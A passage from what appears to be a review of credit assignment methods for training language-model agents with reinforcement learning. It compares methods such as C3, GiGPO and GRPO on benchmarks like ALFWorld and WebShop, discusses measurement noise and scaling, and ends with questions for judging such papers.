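| C3, with 4 continuations | 0.69 |
| A second set of 16 continuations | 0.73 |

Training the critic on up to four times as many rollouts didn't close the gap. The reference is noisy too, so even perfect credit would have a correlation of only about $\sqrt{0.73} \approx 0.85$ with it. The test is more informative about the critic than about C3, because C3 uses the same kind of measurement as the reference. The state was also unusually easy to restore, because everything the models read was in the recorded text.

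The measurements became much less reliable in longer chains. For the first message, the correlation between two halves of the continuations was 0.64 with two models, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. From two to ten models, the noise variance roughly doubled and the variance of the true effects fell from 0.077 to 0.003. By the paper's formula, the ten-model chain would need about a hundred continuations per half, instead of two, to be as reliable as the two-model chain.

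More accurate credit led to better training. Over five seeds with eight rollouts per problem, the two-model team reached 82.8% on MATH500 with C3 and 74.5% with credit for whole rollouts. Training with C3 also generated fewer messages, 10 per problem instead of 16, because its rollouts shared their opening. In these runs, answers were limited to 512 tokens. With a limit of 2,048 and one training run per method, C3 improved on the starting model by 2.3 points on average and a critic-based method by 1.2.

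PROVER's measurements test whether a judge can find useful turns. On the search task, the measured success rate rose across 58.5% to 72.4% of the segments the judges chose, depending on the judge, compared with 19.5% of random segments. The judges clearly do better than chance, but a positive estimate is weak evidence about any one segment. If the true success rate is 25% both before and after a segment, eight continuations from each point will show a rise about 39% of the time. Since PROVER discards negative estimates, a segment with no effect would still receive an average bonus of about 0.08.

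*Skip-Connected Rollouts for Mid-Trajectory Rewards in GRPO* (2026) compares estimated advantages with near-exact ones. In groups of eight responses with mixed outcomes, the estimates often had the right sign less than half the time. Estimates from sampled continuations became almost perfectly accurate only with 8,192 samples. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) checks widely used credit signals for agents against replayed actions in ALFWorld. It describes its evidence as sensitive to the choice of controls and warns against reading too much into scores for single steps.

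### Longer training and larger models

Many of the ALFWorld comparisons stop after about 150 updates, when the weaker method may still be improving. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports longer training runs for 7B models. GiGPO led GRPO by 23.4 points after 150 updates (93.2% against 69.8%), but by only 13.5 points after 280. GiGPO also improved after update 150, reaching 98.1% at update 470. At least part of its early lead therefore came from faster learning, which is valuable but not the same as better final performance.

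There is little evidence from larger models. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) lists testing only 1.5B and 7B models as a limitation, and most of the field shares this limitation. SALT is an exception, as it was tested with a 32B model on AppWorld. Adding it to GRPO raised success from 61.5% to 66.2% on the normal test set but only from 36.3% to 36.8% on the harder one. With RLOO, the larger gain was on the harder set. These averages again come from repeated evaluations, so the pattern could be noise.

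Stronger starting models also leave less room for improvement. With Qwen3.5-4B, Jung and colleagues found that GiGPO beat GRPO by three points on ALFWorld, where GRPO already scored 93.8%, but lost to it by five on WebShop. Even a very large model can do poorly on WebShop without training. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* reports a success rate of 17.2% for an untrained 397B model, far below that of a trained 1.5B model. Success on WebShop seems to depend heavily on learning that environment, so gains there may not predict gains for a large general-purpose agent.

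Most accounts of large-scale training, including the Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 report, describe simple credit assignment. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that GRPO is quickly becoming the standard for agents. These accounts show what developers find practical, but they are weak evidence that finer credit assignment stops helping at scale, since developers may choose a simpler method because it is easier to run.

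### Questions to put to a paper

- Did the researchers rerun the baseline or copy its score?
- Did both methods get the same tokens, tool calls, hours and tuning effort?
- Does an ablation keep the rollouts and change only the credit?
- Do the error bars come from separate training runs?
- Did the researchers choose the settings and the checkpoint without using the test tasks?
- Does the gain survive longer training and a stronger starting model?
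- Does the assigned credit agree with effects measured from restored states?
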